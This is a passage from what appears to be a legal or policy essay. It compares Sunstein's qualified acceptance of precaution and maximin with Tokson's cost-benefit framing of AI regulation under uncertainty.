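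Sunstein has moved part of the way toward precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation also carries risks, but he made room for special care about catastrophes. He has since written that maximin can be reasonable when officials cannot assign probabilities, the worst case is disastrous, and avoiding it does not cost too much. The last condition still requires officials to compare costs. Tokson similarly says that regulation would be unjustified if the uncertain benefits of AI that it blocked outweighed the uncertain harms. He and a cost-benefit analyst therefore disagree less about whether to weigh benefits against harms than about what an official should do before anyone can weigh them well.
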